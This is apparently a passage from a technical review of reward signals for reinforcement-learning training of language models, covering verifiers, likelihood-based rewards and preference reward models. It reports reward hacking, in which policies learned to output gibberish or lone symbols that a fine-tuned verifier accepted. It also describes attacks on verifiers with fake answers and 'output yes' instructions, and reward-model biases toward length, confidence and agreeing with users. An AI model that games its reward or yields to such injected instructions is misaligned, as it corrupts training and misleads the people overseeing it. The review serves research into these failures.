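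The 14% rejection rate mentioned earlier comes from the 86% average recall of only one of the three rule-based checkers, a simple string-matching checker from the training library VERL. On the same responses, Math-Verify averaged 93% and the Qwen-Math checker 92%. Recall was lower on harder datasets and for stronger models. On general science questions, it was only 35% for the VERL checker, 47% for Math-Verify and 58% for Qwen-Math.

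Huang and colleagues built a hybrid in which DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small general reasoning model, rechecks answers that the rule-based Math-Verify rejects. Alone, the small model accepted only about 76% of correct answers, partly because it overthought easy cases. Adding it to Math-Verify raised average recall from about 93% to 96% and lowered precision from 99.5% to 98%.

They then trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on DeepScaleR. The model's average score on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 41.0% to 55.0% with Math-Verify alone and to 57.3% with the hybrid. Training with the hybrid took 25.7% longer, but training longer with Math-Verify alone did not close the gap.

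A hybrid verifier that applies rules first and sends only the rejected responses to a model protects recall but does not improve precision. It accepts a response if either check accepts it, so every nonsensical answer that the rules correctly reject still goes to the model. A policy that finds an answer the model always accepts can therefore collect the full reward, however strict the rules are.

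### A more accurate verifier that the policy exploited

Huang and colleagues next tried to improve the hybrid by fine-tuning its small model. They sampled responses to 1,000 questions and had GPT-4o grade them. The small model then judged each response several times, and the researchers fine-tuned it on about 20,000 of its own judgments that matched GPT-4o's verdict. On answers that Math-Verify had rejected, fine-tuning raised the verifier's recall from 49% to 62% and its precision from 68% to 73%.

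With this verifier in the hybrid, training looked normal for about 450 iterations, and then the reward rose sharply. To check the run, Huang and colleagues had GPT-4o grade the policy's responses to 1,000 training questions at each checkpoint, as an oracle reward. The oracle reward diverged from the training reward at the same point and fell steeply towards the end, along with benchmark accuracy. Even the best checkpoint averaged only 55.6%, barely above the result for rules alone.

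The policy had learned to produce answers that the verifier wrongly accepted, mostly single symbols, such as an opening brace, or long strings of gibberish. Huang and colleagues had set the KL coefficient to zero, so the training objective didn't penalize the policy for moving away from its starting model.

The same failure occurred on other datasets. On Skywork-OR1, another mathematics collection, the two rewards diverged at about step 400, and the policy scored 55.5%, compared with 58.7% when trained with rules alone. On general science questions, the rewards diverged after about 200 steps. That policy scored 35.9% on GPQA, slightly below its score of 36.4% before training. Training with Math-Verify alone raised the score to 41.4%.

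Huang and colleagues also attacked a range of verifiers directly by pairing 471 questions with 13 kinds of fake answer, including empty symbols, gibberish, statements that the answer is correct and instructions to output "yes". The table compares how four verifiers performed against these attacks and as the second stage of a hybrid verifier on DeepScaleR.

| Model behind the rules | Output | Recall on rule-rejected answers | Average attack success | AIME 2024 | Six-benchmark average | Exploited in training? |
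|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 15.3 | 55.0 | No |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, not fine-tuned | Reasoning, verdict | 49% | 12.3% | 20.4 | 57.3 | No |
| The same model, fine-tuned | Reasoning, verdict | 62% | 18.8% | 17.8 | 55.6 | Yes |
| general-verifier | Reasoning, verdict | 86% | 7.7% | 18.4 | 57.0 | No |
| xVerify-3B | Verdict only | 78% | 0.4% | 21.7 | – | No |

xVerify-3B, the discriminative verifier, resisted almost every attack. In training, its reward exceeded the oracle reward by less than 0.004 at all seven checkpoints reported, up to step 550, and the gap did not grow. The AIME score of 21.7% comes from the last of these checkpoints. It is the highest in the table, though its lead over the original hybrid is less than half a problem on a 30-problem test.

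general-verifier complicates any simple lesson about fine-tuning or written reasoning. It is fine-tuned and generative, like the verifier that failed, yet the policy did not exploit it. It also did better than rules alone on Skywork-OR1 (60.6% against 58.7%) and on GPQA (45.0% against 41.4%). These runs differ in several ways from the one in which Aggarwal and colleagues saw general-verifier make a policy worse. Huang and colleagues used a different base model, questions with simpler answers, and Math-Verify as a first check.

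### Why the discriminative verifier may have held up

Huang and colleagues offer two explanations for why generative verifiers are easier to attack than discriminative ones. One is that a misleading answer can steer the many tokens of reasoning that a generative verifier produces before its verdict, whereas a discriminative verifier produces no intermediate text.

In one of their examples, the reference answer was 0.3 and the policy's answer was a single meaningless character. In its reasoning, the verifier wrongly described the answer as the set {0.3}, then argued that a set with one element is equivalent to that element. This faulty reasoning led it to accept the answer and reward the policy.

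The other explanation is that the two kinds of verifier are trained differently. A discriminative verifier learns only to separate correct answers from incorrect ones, which should teach it to ignore features unrelated to correctness. A generative verifier learns to produce whole passages of text, and Huang and colleagues suggest that it may pick up accidental associations, such as one between a confident style and a favorable verdict.

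The experiments are consistent with both explanations but cannot test either separately. xVerify-3B differs from the exploited verifier in its output, but it also has twice as many parameters, and Chen and colleagues trained it on responses from many models, with human checks and deliberate variations in format. The training data could explain the result. Size probably does not, because the 0.5-billion-parameter xVerify was even harder to fool, with an average attack success of 0.1%. A fair test would be to fine-tune one model twice on the same labels, once to reason first and once to give only a verdict, but Huang and colleagues did not run one.

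Verifiers that write out their reasoning are not always easy to fool. Qwen2.5-72B, used as a generative judge, fell for only 1.2% of the attacks on average. The mathematics-specialized version of the same size fell for 12.0%, so training can greatly affect how easily a model is fooled, even when its size and form of output stay the same.

The effect of fine-tuning is also uncertain. Huang and colleagues gave the fine-tuned verifiers the original question and the two answers, but gave the other verifiers only the answers. Some of the change in accuracy and vulnerability could therefore come from the different prompt.

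It is also unclear why the policy exploited the fine-tuned model but not the original, since the original also accepted empty symbols, in 23.6% of attacks compared with 29.5% after fine-tuning. Huang and colleagues suggest that their policies were not strong enough to exploit the original. But even a weak policy can output an opening brace, and the same base policy did so in the run with the fine-tuned verifier. There was only one run per verifier on each dataset, so chance may have determined whether the policy tried such an answer often enough to be rewarded for it.

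Huang and colleagues nevertheless recommend discriminative verifiers wherever training needs a learned one. Results from Su and colleagues give this recommendation some independent support. RM-7B also outputs a verdict without reasoning, and policies trained on its rewards kept improving up to 100,000 questions, with no sign of the collapse that followed iteration 450. But RM-7B had learned to imitate the verdicts of the same model that graded those tests, so any error the two shared would not have shown up in the scores.

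## Rewards from the model's own probability of the reference answer

Every verifier described so far scores an answer that the policy wrote, so training can teach the policy to write answers that the verifier wrongly accepts. Another group of methods uses no verifier. After the policy reasons about a question, a program puts the reference answer where the policy's answer would go and computes the probability that the policy assigns to it. That probability, or a number computed from it, is the reward. The assumption is that good reasoning makes the correct answer easier to predict.

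### The probability of the whole answer

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, proposed the simplest version, VeriFree. The policy samples its reasoning z for a question q and stops where the answer would begin. The program appends the reference answer a*, and one pass through the model gives the probability of each of its n tokens, given everything before it. The reward is the product:

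r = π(a* | q, z) = p_1 × p_2 × … × p_n

This reward has the same expected value as an exact-match reward, but it doesn't depend on which answer the policy samples. Suppose that after some reasoning the policy has a 30% chance of writing exactly the reference answer. An exact-match checker would give that reasoning a reward of 1 in 30% of attempts and 0 in the rest, while VeriFree gives it 0.3 every time. Zhou and colleagues prove that VeriFree's updates are never noisier than those from exact matching.

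Each VeriFree update has two parts. The first reinforces or discourages the reasoning according to its advantage. The second trains the policy to write the reference answer after that reasoning, with a weight equal to the reward. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, the reasoning ends with "7 apples" when the answer is 6. The policy assigns "6" a low probability, so VeriFree barely trains it to write "6". Some earlier methods gave the second part a fixed weight, which would teach the policy to write an answer that contradicts its reasoning.

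Zhou and colleagues compared VeriFree with general-verifier by training Qwen3 base models of three sizes on about 61,000 questions. VeriFree raised the 8-billion-parameter model's score from 59.8% to 67.2% on MMLU-Pro and from 31.0% to 38.0% on SuperGPQA, while general-verifier raised it to 65.9% and 37.1%, respectively. For the two smaller models, the methods' scores were within a percentage point of each other.

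The main benefit is that there is no external verifier for the policy to exploit. VeriFree doesn't score the policy's own answer, so replacing that answer with an opening brace earns no reward. Bad reasoning can still be rewarded if it happens to make the reference answer more probable. In the 8-billion-parameter run, the average probability of the reference answer and accuracy on MMLU-Pro rose together (correlation 0.82), with no sign of the divergence that Huang and colleagues saw with their fine-tuned verifier.

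### Why long answers need a different formula

Zhou and colleagues kept only questions whose reference answers had fewer than seven tokens. A product of probabilities shrinks with every token, as a simple example shows. Suppose weak reasoning gives every token of the reference a probability of 0.8, and strong reasoning gives every token 0.9:

| Reference answer | Reasoning | Product | Mean | Logarithm of the product |
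|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 tokens | Weak | 0.33 | 0.80 | −1.1 |
| 5 tokens | Strong | 0.59 | 0.90 | −0.5 |
| 200 tokens | Weak | 4 × 10⁻²⁰ | 0.80 | −44.6 |
| 200 tokens | Strong | 7 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.90 | −21.1 |

With 200 tokens, both products are practically zero, and so is the difference between them. Unlike GRPO, VeriFree doesn't divide by the standard deviation, which would enlarge the difference, so the policy learns almost nothing. The difference between the mean token probabilities is the same at any length, and the difference between the logarithms of the products grows with length.

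Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025) use the mean of the token probabilities, (p_1 + … + p_n) / n, in *RLPR*. They point out that the product can change greatly because of a single unlikely token, such as a synonym the policy would not have chosen. If three tokens have probabilities 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9, raising the first to 0.05 makes the product five times as large but raises the mean only from 0.54 to 0.55. Because a single token has so little effect on the mean, the mean can also hide a serious error. In a ten-token diagnosis whose meaning depends on the word "not", reducing that word's probability from 0.9 to 0.1 lowers the mean by only 0.08.

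RLPR makes two further adjustments. It subtracts the score that the reference gets with no reasoning at all, r′, and clips the result to between 0 and 1:

r̂ = clip(r − r′, 0, 1)

This is meant to reward only what the reasoning adds. However, r′ is the same for every rollout of a question, so subtracting it leaves group-relative advantages unchanged. Only the clipping can change them, because it sets the reward to zero when the reasoning makes the reference answer less likely. RLPR also drops questions whose rewards vary little between rollouts, so that GRPO does not enlarge tiny differences. The threshold follows the recent average of this variation.

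Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 77,000 non-mathematical questions and tested each design choice. On TheoremQA, a set of science questions that require applying theorems, the full method scored 55.4%. Removing the subtraction and clipping lowered this to 52.7%, and removing the filter lowered it to 52.5%. Replacing the mean with the likelihood of the whole answer lowered it to 33.5%, below the model's score of 41.4% before training.

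RLPR averaged 53.6% over seven benchmarks, compared with 52.6% for a rule-based checker, 52.0% for the released General-Reasoner model and 49.4% for VeriFree. Its lead over the rule-based checker was larger on Llama 3.1 8B (42.3% against 38.5%) and smaller on Gemma 2 2B (26.0% against 25.3%). Gupta and Joshi caution that the same method gets different scores in papers that use different graders for evaluation.

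Yu and colleagues also had people label responses to 50 general questions, then measured how often each reward ranked a correct response above a wrong one (AUC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). The rule-based checker scored 0.61 and general-verifier 0.69, while Gupta and Joshi put the probability reward at about 0.90. Part of the gap arises because AUC counts ties as half right, and yes-or-no verdicts produce many ties while continuous scores produce almost none.

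### JEPO and the logarithm

Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, use logarithms instead. Their method, JEPO, aims to raise the log-probability that the policy writes the reference answer, averaged over all the reasoning it might produce. Nobody can sum over all possible reasoning, so JEPO maximizes something that is never larger. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a logarithm is at most the logarithm of the average:

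E_z[log π(a* | q, z)] ≤ log E_z[π(a* | q, z)]

Suppose the policy has two equally likely ways of reasoning, and the reference answer has probability 0.9 after one and 0.1 after the other. The average probability is 0.5, whose logarithm is −0.69. The bound is the average of the two logarithms, −1.20, so it is quite loose. JEPO's main version tightens it by averaging the probabilities of several rollouts before taking the logarithm. The bound approaches the true value as the number of rollouts grows.

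The change also affects how much each rollout counts. JEPO computes a rollout's advantage as the log of the whole group's average probability minus the log of the other rollouts' average probability. For a group of these two rollouts, the advantages are +1.61 and −0.59 before rescaling. With plain log-probability rewards, they would be +2.20 and −2.20. JEPO therefore discourages a failed attempt much less when another attempt at the same question succeeded.

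Like VeriFree, JEPO trains the policy directly on the reference answer, but it doesn't give this training term less weight when the reasoning is poor. Tang and colleagues found that the weight had to be small for short mathematical answers, and suggested that a large weight makes the policy memorize answers regardless of its reasoning. With a small weight, JEPO did about as well on the MATH test set as reinforcement learning with a SymPy-based checker.

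### Correct answers in different words

All three formulas under-reward correct answers that are written differently from the reference. Suppose a policy's reasoning concludes that the answer is one half, and the policy is equally likely to write "1/2" or "0.5". If the reference is "1/2", VeriFree's reward is 0.5, although the policy is certain to be right. Reasoning that leads to "1/2" 60% of the time and to a wrong fraction otherwise would get a higher reward, 0.6. Gupta and Joshi describe VeriFree as trading the false positives of learned verifiers for the false negatives of exact matching.

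Adding up the probabilities of all equivalent answers would solve this, but Tang and colleagues note that listing them is difficult or impossible. Zhou and colleagues tried a limited version, adding correct variants that another model had produced for 12,000 mathematics problems, and saw slight gains. Mathematical answers are short and vary little, so this result is weak evidence about answers written in sentences.

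Xiao, Xu and Cao (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward*, try to credit paraphrases without listing them. Their reward, CER, does depend on the answer a that the policy wrote. It measures how probable the reference is after the kinds of reasoning that lead to a. With M sampled solutions s_1 to s_M, the estimate is

r(a) = Σ_j π(a | q, s_j) · π(a* | q, s_j) / Σ_j π(a | q, s_j)

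This is an average of the reference's probability over the solutions, and a solution counts for more if it makes a more likely. Xiao and colleagues use the question "Is quantum physics deterministic?", with the reference answer "No". Here is a calculation with two solutions and invented probabilities:

| Answer | Probability after solution 1 | Probability after solution 2 | CER |
|---|---|---|---|
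| "No" (the reference) | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.49 |
| "It is not deterministic" | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.49 |
| "Yes" | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.02 |
| A meaningless symbol | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.26 |

The paraphrase gets the same reward as the reference because the same solution leads to both. The last row shows a weakness in the formula. An answer that is equally unlikely after every solution gets a reward equal to the average probability of the reference, which can be far higher than the reward for a wrong answer. Nothing in the accuracy results suggests that policies learned to exploit this.

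CER can also reward near misses. For a counting question with the answer 14, Xiao and colleagues report rewards of 0.752 for 14, 0.313 for 13 and 0.00004 for 94. Whether 13 deserves partial credit depends on the task. Xiao and colleagues also prove that CER has the same expected value as exact matching. A policy that always wrote a correct paraphrase and had no chance of writing the reference itself would therefore receive no reward.

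The table gives average accuracy on six benchmarks after training on 50,000 non-mathematical questions, with training times for the smaller model.

| Reward | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base | Training time (4B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 30.8 | 38.9 | – |
| Exact match | 46.5 | 49.5 | 45.2 hours |
| Rule-based checker | 47.6 | 51.7 | 54.7 hours |
| VeriFree | 44.9 | 48.4 | 58.7 hours |
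| general-verifier | 47.7 | 51.8 | 57.5 hours |
| CER, 16 solutions | 48.7 | 52.3 | 67.4 hours |

CER leads general-verifier by at most a point and took the longest to train. With four solutions instead of 16, CER took 55.6 hours and scored 48.0%. VeriFree scored lower than exact matching, even though the two have the same expected reward, and took slightly longer to train than general-verifier. Longer reference answers may explain VeriFree's low score, since Xiao and colleagues describe no length limit like the one Zhou and colleagues used.

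### Proofs and open-ended prompts

Probability rewards would be most useful for long answers, where no program can check the result and even a learned verifier may be unreliable. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues, 2026) compared the formulas on short and long answers, using 3-billion-parameter Llama and Qwen models.

On MATH, they measured accuracy both with greedy decoding, where the model always picks its most likely next token, and with random sampling from the model's probabilities.

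| Reward | Llama, greedy | Llama, sampled | Qwen, greedy | Qwen, sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 42.7 | 41.4 | 55.9 | 55.4 |
| Probability (VeriFree) | 44.2 | 41.4 | 56.5 | 53.3 |
| Mean probability (as in RLPR) | 44.0 | 38.4 | 57.4 | 47.3 |
| Log-probability | 43.3 | 34.7 | 56.8 | 44.2 |

The reward formula hardly matters with greedy decoding, but log-probability does much worse with sampling. A log-probability reward heavily penalizes assigning almost no probability to the right answer, so the policy learns to keep some probability on every plausible answer. Random sampling then picks wrong answers more often.

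For long answers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues used about 50,000 proofs and about 50,000 general instructions from a dataset called Alpaca. They couldn't check correctness, so they measured perplexity on reference answers held out from training. A perplexity of 3 means that the model is as uncertain about each token as if it were choosing among three equally likely ones. The baseline was supervised fine-tuning on the reference answers, with no reasoning. These are the results for Llama, with the length of the written reasoning in tokens:

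| Training | Proofs: perplexity | Proofs: reasoning length | Instructions: perplexity | Instructions: reasoning length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.62 | 474 | 3.85 | 134 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 3.04 | 5 | 2.56 | 5 |
| Log-probability | 3.04 | 9 | 2.56 | 14 |
| JEPO | 3.04 | 34 | 2.57 | 15 |
| Mean probability | 3.05 | 9 | 2.59 | 9 |
| Probability (VeriFree) | 3.62 | 470 | 4.84 | 59 |

VeriFree learned nothing from the proofs, as expected, because the probability of a long answer is a product of many token probabilities and so is close to zero. Log-probability rewards only matched supervised fine-tuning, and the policy almost stopped reasoning. The reasoning lengths include formatting tokens, so little or no reasoning remained, and reinforcement learning became in effect supervised fine-tuning that used more compute. Qwen's results were similar, with log-probability rewards reducing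 reasoning to 5 tokens on proofs and 17 on instructions.

Kwiatkowski and colleagues traced the start of this collapse to the untrained models. Among rollouts for the same question, those with longer reasoning tended to have a lower log-probability for the reference answer, so the first updates favored short reasoning. Reasoning length also dipped on mathematics questions, but it recovered. They can't fully explain the difference. One possibility they suggest is that a model can do some reasoning internally while it writes a long answer, which makes written reasoning beforehand less useful.

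A stronger KL penalty or a penalty for short reasoning kept the reasoning long but made the reference answers less probable. In another attempt, Kwiatkowski and colleagues first fine-tuned the model to write reference answers after its own reasoning. The reasoning then settled at 100 to 200 tokens, but perplexity still only matched that of supervised fine-tuning.

Tang and colleagues got a better result on proofs. Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters predicted held-out proofs better after training with JEPO than after supervised fine-tuning. According to Kwiatkowski and colleagues, those runs were about ten times as long, with larger batches and a lower learning rate, so the reasoning may help only with much more computation. Without the part of JEPO that trains directly on the reference, the 70-billion-parameter model leveled off at a worse likelihood.

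Both experiments measured how well the policy predicted one particular proof, although a theorem can have many, and neither tested whether the policy could write valid proofs. Tang and colleagues found that, even on another set of mathematics problems with shorter answers, training with a SymPy-based checker raised accuracy without making the reference answers more probable. These methods also need a reference answer for every training question, so they can't be used for tasks where people can only say which of two responses is better.

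## Reward models trained on preferences

When a task has no reference answer, a developer can still collect preference pairs. The standard way to turn them into a reward uses a model of paired comparisons that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry proposed in 1952.

### From comparisons to a score

Bradley and Terry gave each item a positive strength s and assumed that item a beats item b with probability s_a / (s_a + s_b). An item of strength 3 therefore beats an item of strength 1 three times out of four. A reward model's score r can be negative, so the strength is exp(r), and the formula becomes

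P(a preferred to b) = exp(r(a)) / (exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b))) = σ(r(a) − r(b))

where σ(d) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d)) is the sigmoid, a function that turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 4 gives 98%.

The reward model is usually a language model with a different last layer. As Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RRC*, describe it, the network reads the prompt and one response, and a linear layer converts its final internal state into a single number. Training minimizes

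loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

averaged over the preference pairs. If the chosen response leads by 2, the loss is 0.13. If it trails by 2, the loss is 2.13. The gradient pushes the two scores apart with a force of 1 − σ(d), where d is the chosen response's lead, so the pairs that the model ranks wrongly have the most influence.

Graders often disagree. If seven out of ten prefer response A to response B, the loss is lowest when A's score exceeds B's by log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. The gap between two scores therefore estimates how consistently graders would choose one response over the other. A small improvement that everyone notices can produce a larger gap than a serious error that half the graders miss.

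The training loss depends only on the differences between scores for responses to the same prompt. Adding 10 to the score of every response to one prompt would leave the loss unchanged, so a score of 3 on one prompt can't be compared with a score of 1 on another, and no particular score separates right answers from wrong ones. A constant offset doesn't affect GRPO, because GRPO subtracts the average score of the group of responses to each prompt.

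### When the responses are nearly equal

GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which can make a slight difference count as much as a large one, discards useful information here, because under the Bradley–Terry model the size of a gap has a meaning. Here are two groups of four rollouts with invented scores:

| | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | 1.04, 1.00, 0.98, 0.98 | 5, 1, −1, −1 |
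| Predicted chance that a grader prefers the best to the worst | 51.5% | 99.8% |
| GRPO advantages | +1.63, 0, −0.82, −0.82 | +1.63, 0, −0.82, −0.82 |
| Advantages without the division | +0.04, 0, −0.02, −0.02 | +4, 0, −2, −2 |

*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with only two rollouts per prompt, normalization keeps only the sign of the difference between their rewards. The advantages are therefore the same whether the reward model barely separates the two responses or separates them by a wide margin.

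*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) treats each reward as true quality plus random noise. The variance of the rewards in a group is then roughly the sum of the quality and noise variances, and dividing by the group's standard deviation rescales that total to one. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. If the true qualities have a standard deviation of 1, noise accounts for about 1% of the variance in the advantages. If the responses are nearly equal in quality, with a standard deviation of 0.05, noise accounts for 80%, but the update is just as large.

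The same paper tested the effect by training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on open-ended prompts with a Bradley–Terry reward. Removing the division raised the model's win rate from 57.0% to 61.2% on AlpacaEval 2.0, and from 61.1% to 68.1% on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard v2.0. In both benchmarks, a judge model compares the trained model's responses with those of a baseline model. On mathematics with rewards of 0 or 1, removing the division made little difference.

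*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), a study of language models that recommend items, helps explain why binary rewards are safer when training divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards. In a group of eight with at least one success and one failure, the standard deviation of binary rewards lies between 0.33 and 0.5, so the divisor varies by at most a factor of 1.51. Fractional rewards, such as the share of 40 people who named an item, have no such minimum, so a very small divisor can amplify small differences in reward. One training run with fractional rewards diverged after about 850 steps. Another, with a control on length, trained normally and did better with the division than without it, so the paper treats the amplification as a worst case.

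### What graders can see

A preference pair doesn't record whether either response was correct. If both solutions to a physics problem are wrong, the grader still picks one, and the reward model learns to score it higher than the other. When the policy trains, if all four rollouts in a group are wrong, the reward model still ranks them, and GRPO reinforces the one with the highest score.

Graders can see that a page of algebra is detailed, neatly laid out and confident far faster than they can check it. Suppose they chose the longer response in 60% of pairs, and the reward model cannot distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones. Its loss is lowest when it scores the longer response log(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41 higher. If a policy then writes two long solutions and two short ones of equal quality, normalizing the rewards within the group gives the long ones an advantage of +1 and the short ones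 −1. All the policy learns from that prompt is to write longer solutions, even though the graders' preference for length was mild.

Researchers have found several such features. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) covers length, bold text and other matters of style. *BiasReducer* (2026) uses benchmarks that also test for a preference for emojis, and for assertive language even when the confidence doesn't reflect correctness. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reviews earlier work and reports that longer responses are over-represented among the chosen ones in preference datasets. It also cites a 2024 study in which agreement with the user's beliefs was among the best predictors of human preference. The bias toward agreement is probably the most harmful for a reasoning task, because a user who asks for an explanation may already believe the wrong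 one.

The size of these effects depends on the data and the reward model. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found a consistent but modest preference for longer responses, and almost no difference in how often chosen and rejected responses contained polite phrases. *One Bias After Another* (2026) had reward models choose between correct and incorrect solutions to GSM8K problems and varied the length of the correct ones. An older DeBERTa-based model rewarded verbosity, while some state-of-the-art models penalized it, apparently because their developers had overcorrected.

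Trying to remove one bias can have side effects. According to *Reward Bias Substitution*, two methods for reducing the influence of response length also made reward models less accurate overall and more than doubled their failures on prompts where graders preferred the longer response. The paper mainly argues that a policy that can no longer gain reward by writing more will shift to other ways of gaining it, most likely flattery and expressed confidence.

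There is little direct evidence on how often human preferences match correctness. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), annotators compared 96 pairs of answers and rated 39 pairs as equally good. In 41 of the other 57 (72%), their choice agreed with a correctness score from a language-model judge. The sample is small (95% confidence interval 59% to 82%), and the comparison was meant to check the judge rather than the annotators. But if the judge's scores were right, more than a quarter of these preferences would be wrong labels for a reward model meant to learn correctness.

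### RLLM: a judge that reasons, trained on correctness

Unlike a scalar reward model, a generative judge can redo a calculation or look for a missing case before it gives a score. Developers can also train it on correctness labels instead of preference labels. Aggarwal and colleagues did both in RLLM (reinforcement learning with a language model as the reward model), which uses reinforcement learning to train the judge and the policy separately.

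The judge's training data came from mathematics questions whose answers are hard for a program to check. Qwen3-1.7B, which would later be the policy, generated 16 responses to each question, and GPT-OSS-120B labeled each response correct or incorrect, which gave a balanced set of 18,774 examples. Qwen3-32B, a much larger model than the policy, was then trained as the judge. For each response, it wrote out its reasoning and a score, and it received a reward of 1 if the score matched the label and 0 otherwise. The labels made it possible to check the judgments automatically, even though the original questions had no automatic check.

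In the second stage, the judge scored the policy's rollouts on 3,000 new questions without access to reference answers. The policy received only the score, not the judge's reasoning. The table gives the policy's average accuracy on five mathematics competitions, where final answers are easy to check, and on the physics problems in PrincipiaBench.

| Reward during training | Type | Mathematics | Physics |
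|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | – | 35.2 | 15.6 |
| Athene-RM-8B | Scalar | 29.8 | 13.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (8B) | Scalar | 36.0 | 16.9 |
| AceMath-7B-RM | Scalar, for mathematics | 36.1 | 16.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Reasoning judge, not fine-tuned | 35.7 | 15.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Reasoning judge, not fine-tuned | 38.8 | 17.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Reasoning judge, not fine-tuned | 41.3 | 16.4 |
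| Qwen3-32B | Reasoning judge, not fine-tuned | 41.9 | 16.5 |
| Qwen3-32B, trained as above | Reasoning judge | 43.4 | 18.8 |

The scalar reward models barely helped, and one made the policy clearly worse. Skywork-Reward-V2 was the best public model on RewardBench 2, which tests how well reward models pick the better response, but its high score on this fixed test set did not mean that it gave useful rewards.

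Size alone does not explain the difference. Qwen3-1.7B, judging its own responses, produced a better policy than scalar models four times as large, while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct did no better than those scalar models. The table doesn't show how much of the trained judge's lead comes from written reasoning and how much from its labels, because none of the scalar models in the comparison was trained on the same 18,774 examples.

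Aggarwal and colleagues also compared RLLM with Math-Verify, this time giving both the reference answers. The policy scored 43.2% with a trained judge and 35.7% with Math-Verify. The researchers had chosen these questions because a program like Math-Verify couldn't validate their answers, so the gap is weak evidence about rule-based checkers in general. On questions that Math-Verify could check, the policy scored 39.6% with Math-Verify, 40.9% with the judge, and 41.2% with a judge that had no reference answers.

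After training, the judge with a reference answer gave the right verdict on about 92% of held-out responses, roughly 10 points more than the judge without one. Yet the policies trained with the two judges scored almost the same, at 43.2% and 43.4%. Aggarwal and colleagues note that a judge can assess the whole solution, whereas Math-Verify compares only the final answers. That might partly make up for a missing reference, but they did not test it.

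Meta's summary of the work, *Unified Post-Training via On-Policy-Trained Language Model as a Reward Model*, stresses two conditions for success. First, the judge should train on the policy's own responses. Judges trained on responses from a Llama model or Qwen3-8B became more accurate on similar responses, but the policy scored only 41.1% and 40.4% with them, respectively, slightly less than with an untrained Qwen3-32B as the judge. Second, the judge should be considerably stronger than the policy. Training Qwen3-1.7B to judge its own responses hardly improved its judging accuracy, and the policy's score fell from 38.8% to 37.8%.

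The judge learns from one snapshot of the policy, so its training data goes out of date as the policy changes. These runs trained the policy for at most 1,000 steps, and longer runs might need fresh labels.

### Comparing several responses at once

The RLLM judge scored each response separately for mathematics, but Aggarwal and colleagues had it compare responses side by side for open-ended requests, where correctness is harder to define. The judge read two responses, gave each a score from 0 to 10, and then scored them again with the order reversed, since judges tend to favor one position. A response's reward was its average score over all its comparisons.

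Eight rollouts make 28 pairs, so comparing them all takes a lot of compute. One version reduces this by picking a rollout at random as a pivot and comparing the others only with it. Another shows the judge three rollouts at a time, which takes more compute because there are 56 possible triplets. In this experiment, Qwen3-1.7B was both policy and judge, with no special training for judging. The table gives win rates, with the AlpacaEval figures adjusted for response length.

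| Reward during training | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard, hard prompts | Arena-Hard, creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 37.5 | 6.4 | 6.9 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (scalar) | 43.0 | 6.0 | 8.4 |
| Athene-RM-8B (scalar) | 38.0 | 4.3 | 15.8 |
| Judge, one response at a time | 40.1 | 5.3 | 12.4 |
| Judge, pairs with a pivot | 41.0 | 6.3 | 13.9 |
| Judge, all pairs | 43.9 | 8.5 | 14.7 |
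| Judge, triplets | 42.0 | 10.1 | 13.1 |

Comparing all pairs beat scoring responses individually on every measure. Triplets helped further only on the hard prompts. The scalar models did much better here than in mathematics, as one would expect if preferences capture a pleasant reply better than a valid derivation. Each came close to the judge or beat it on one benchmark.

### RRC: counting wins

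Aggarwal and colleagues had the judge give numerical scores, but Wang and colleagues argue that a generative judge should only rank responses. They trained a scalar model and a generative judge on the same preference data and found that the judge was much better than the scalar model at picking the preferred response, but only slightly better as a source of rewards.

They blame the usual way of extracting a reward, in which the judge compares a rollout with another response and the reward is the probability it gives to the token that names the rollout as the winner. This works poorly when the judge writes out its reasoning first. Once it has written two paragraphs concluding that response A is better, it gives "A" a probability of nearly 1, however narrow the decision was. The probability also reflects the judge's confidence, which may have little to do with how much the responses differ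 in quality.

Their alternative, ranking-based reward construction or RRC, ignores the probability and counts wins. In the self-competitive version, the judge compares every pair of rollouts in a group, and the reward is

r(o_i) = α × (number of other rollouts that o_i beats)

where α is a constant, set to 0.1. In the anchor-guided version, each rollout competes only against a fixed set of responses from a reference policy, called anchors, and the reward counts its wins against them.

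A judge's preferences can form a cycle. If a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, each has one win and the group provides no signal. RRC can repeat each comparison and use the votes to break such cycles. If a beats b by 7 votes to 1, b beats c by 6 to 2, and c beats a by 5 to 3, RRC overrides the last result because it has the least support, and ranks them a, b, c. Without this step, the AlpacaEval score fell by 0.6 points with a 3-billion-parameter judge and by 1.9 with an 8-billion-parameter one.

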